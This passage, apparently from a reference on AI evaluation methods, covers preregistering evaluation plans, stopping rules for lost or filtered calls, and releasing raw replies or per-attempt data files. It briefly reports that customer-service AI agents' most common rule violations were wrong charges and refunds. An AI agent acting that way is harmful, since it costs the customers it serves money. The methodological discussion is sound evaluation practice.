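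*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) proposes preregistration for evaluations in general. Evaluators register their goals, design and plan before the run, and later document and justify any departures. The idea comes partly from medicine, where registering trials in advance makes it harder to hide unwelcome results. The paper argues that factsheets written afterwards can give a false sense of quality. The same criticism applies to a disposition table, because a researcher can fill one in perfectly after trying four denominators and keeping the one that gave the best result.

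For the experiment on medical claims, the registered plan might contain these rules.

| Rule | In the example |
|---|---|
| Categories | the eight final outcomes, with truncated replies counted as answers if they give a verdict |
| Denominator | all calls with a reply from the model, including refusals, with bounds over all 1,000 |
| Retries | up to three, only if the provider rejected the request before the model ran |
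| Token limit | the lowest limit that truncated under 2% of replies in a pilot |
| Stopping level | over 7% of all calls missing, or a gap of over 6 points between conditions |

The pilot needs to be large enough to detect truncation. The International Network suggests trying out prompts on two to five items before tuning the settings on a larger set. If a limit truncates 3% of replies, there is an 86% chance that a test of five items will show no truncation, so the researcher should use the larger set to choose the limit. The pilot should also include both conditions, since the doctor prompts might produce longer replies.

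The stopping level depends on the size of the effect the researcher expects. The earlier threshold, m / (1 − m), implies that the direction of a difference *d* is certain if the missing share in each condition is at most d / (1 + d). For an expected difference of 8 points, the limit is 0.08 / 1.08, or 7.4%, which the example rounds down to 7%. A study looking for a 2-point effect would have to stop at about 2%.

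The limit on the gap between conditions is more a matter of judgement. Under missing-as-failure scoring, a gap of 6 points could produce a false difference of up to 6 points, nearly as large as the expected effect. It also suggests that the experimental change affects how many calls are lost. The finished experiment passes both tests, with 5.5% of calls missing overall and a gap of 5 points, though that gap is large enough to warrant discussion. The bounds are still needed when an experiment passes, because the observed effect may be smaller than expected.

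It makes sense to check the failure counts after about the first 200 calls in each condition, without looking at the agreement rates. A researcher who has seen those rates could stop a run because its results were disappointing and blame the failures. If the losses exceed the limit and have a technical cause, the researcher can fix it, restart both conditions and report the abandoned run. Restarting only the condition with more failures would mean comparing replies from different days, possibly from different versions of the filter.

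If a filter can't be fixed, the researcher can instead estimate how often users of the service receive a reply that agrees with the claim, and report this as a departure from the plan. Blocks would then count as observed outcomes, and little other data would be lost. But the study would answer a different question, so its title and abstract would have to change too.

### Publishing raw responses

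Publishing the replies lets readers check the categories. This matters most when an automatic search sorted the replies, because readers can find mistakes like the missed curly apostrophes in the study by Kashif and colleagues only by looking at the text. Researchers at Princeton University used transcripts of customer-service agents to find that the agents' most common rule violations were wrong charges and refunds, which the final scores didn't show. They want NIST to treat releasing transcripts as a requirement for serious safety evaluation.

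The replies in a study like the one on medical claims would fill a few megabytes, so storing them costs almost nothing, though transcripts of long agent tasks take up far more space. Checking the replies is a larger burden, since 2,000 replies at one minute each take about 33 hours. A model can do a first pass, but someone still has to check a sample of its decisions.

Evaluators have good reasons to withhold some of the text. Published questions and answers can end up in the training data of later models, which would then score too high on the test, so evaluators often keep them private. Replies may also contain instructions for making something dangerous, personal details from real conversations or passages of copyrighted text. In the study of copied text from the start of this reference, a publisher would object to seeing the most important replies online.

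Researchers can still publish a file with one row per attempt, giving the condition, item number, stop reason, token counts, final category and score. This file is enough to recalculate every figure in the two tables above, and publishing it carries much less risk than publishing the full replies. Other researchers could apply to see those replies under an agreement.

Withholding only the worst replies from the public file creates a new missing-data problem for readers. Suppose the researcher removes 40 replies from the doctor condition because they agree with dangerous medical advice. Anyone who rescored the public file would find agreement in 190 of 880 replies, or 21.6% instead of 25.0%. Withheld replies should keep their rows in the file, with the category and score filled in and only the text removed.
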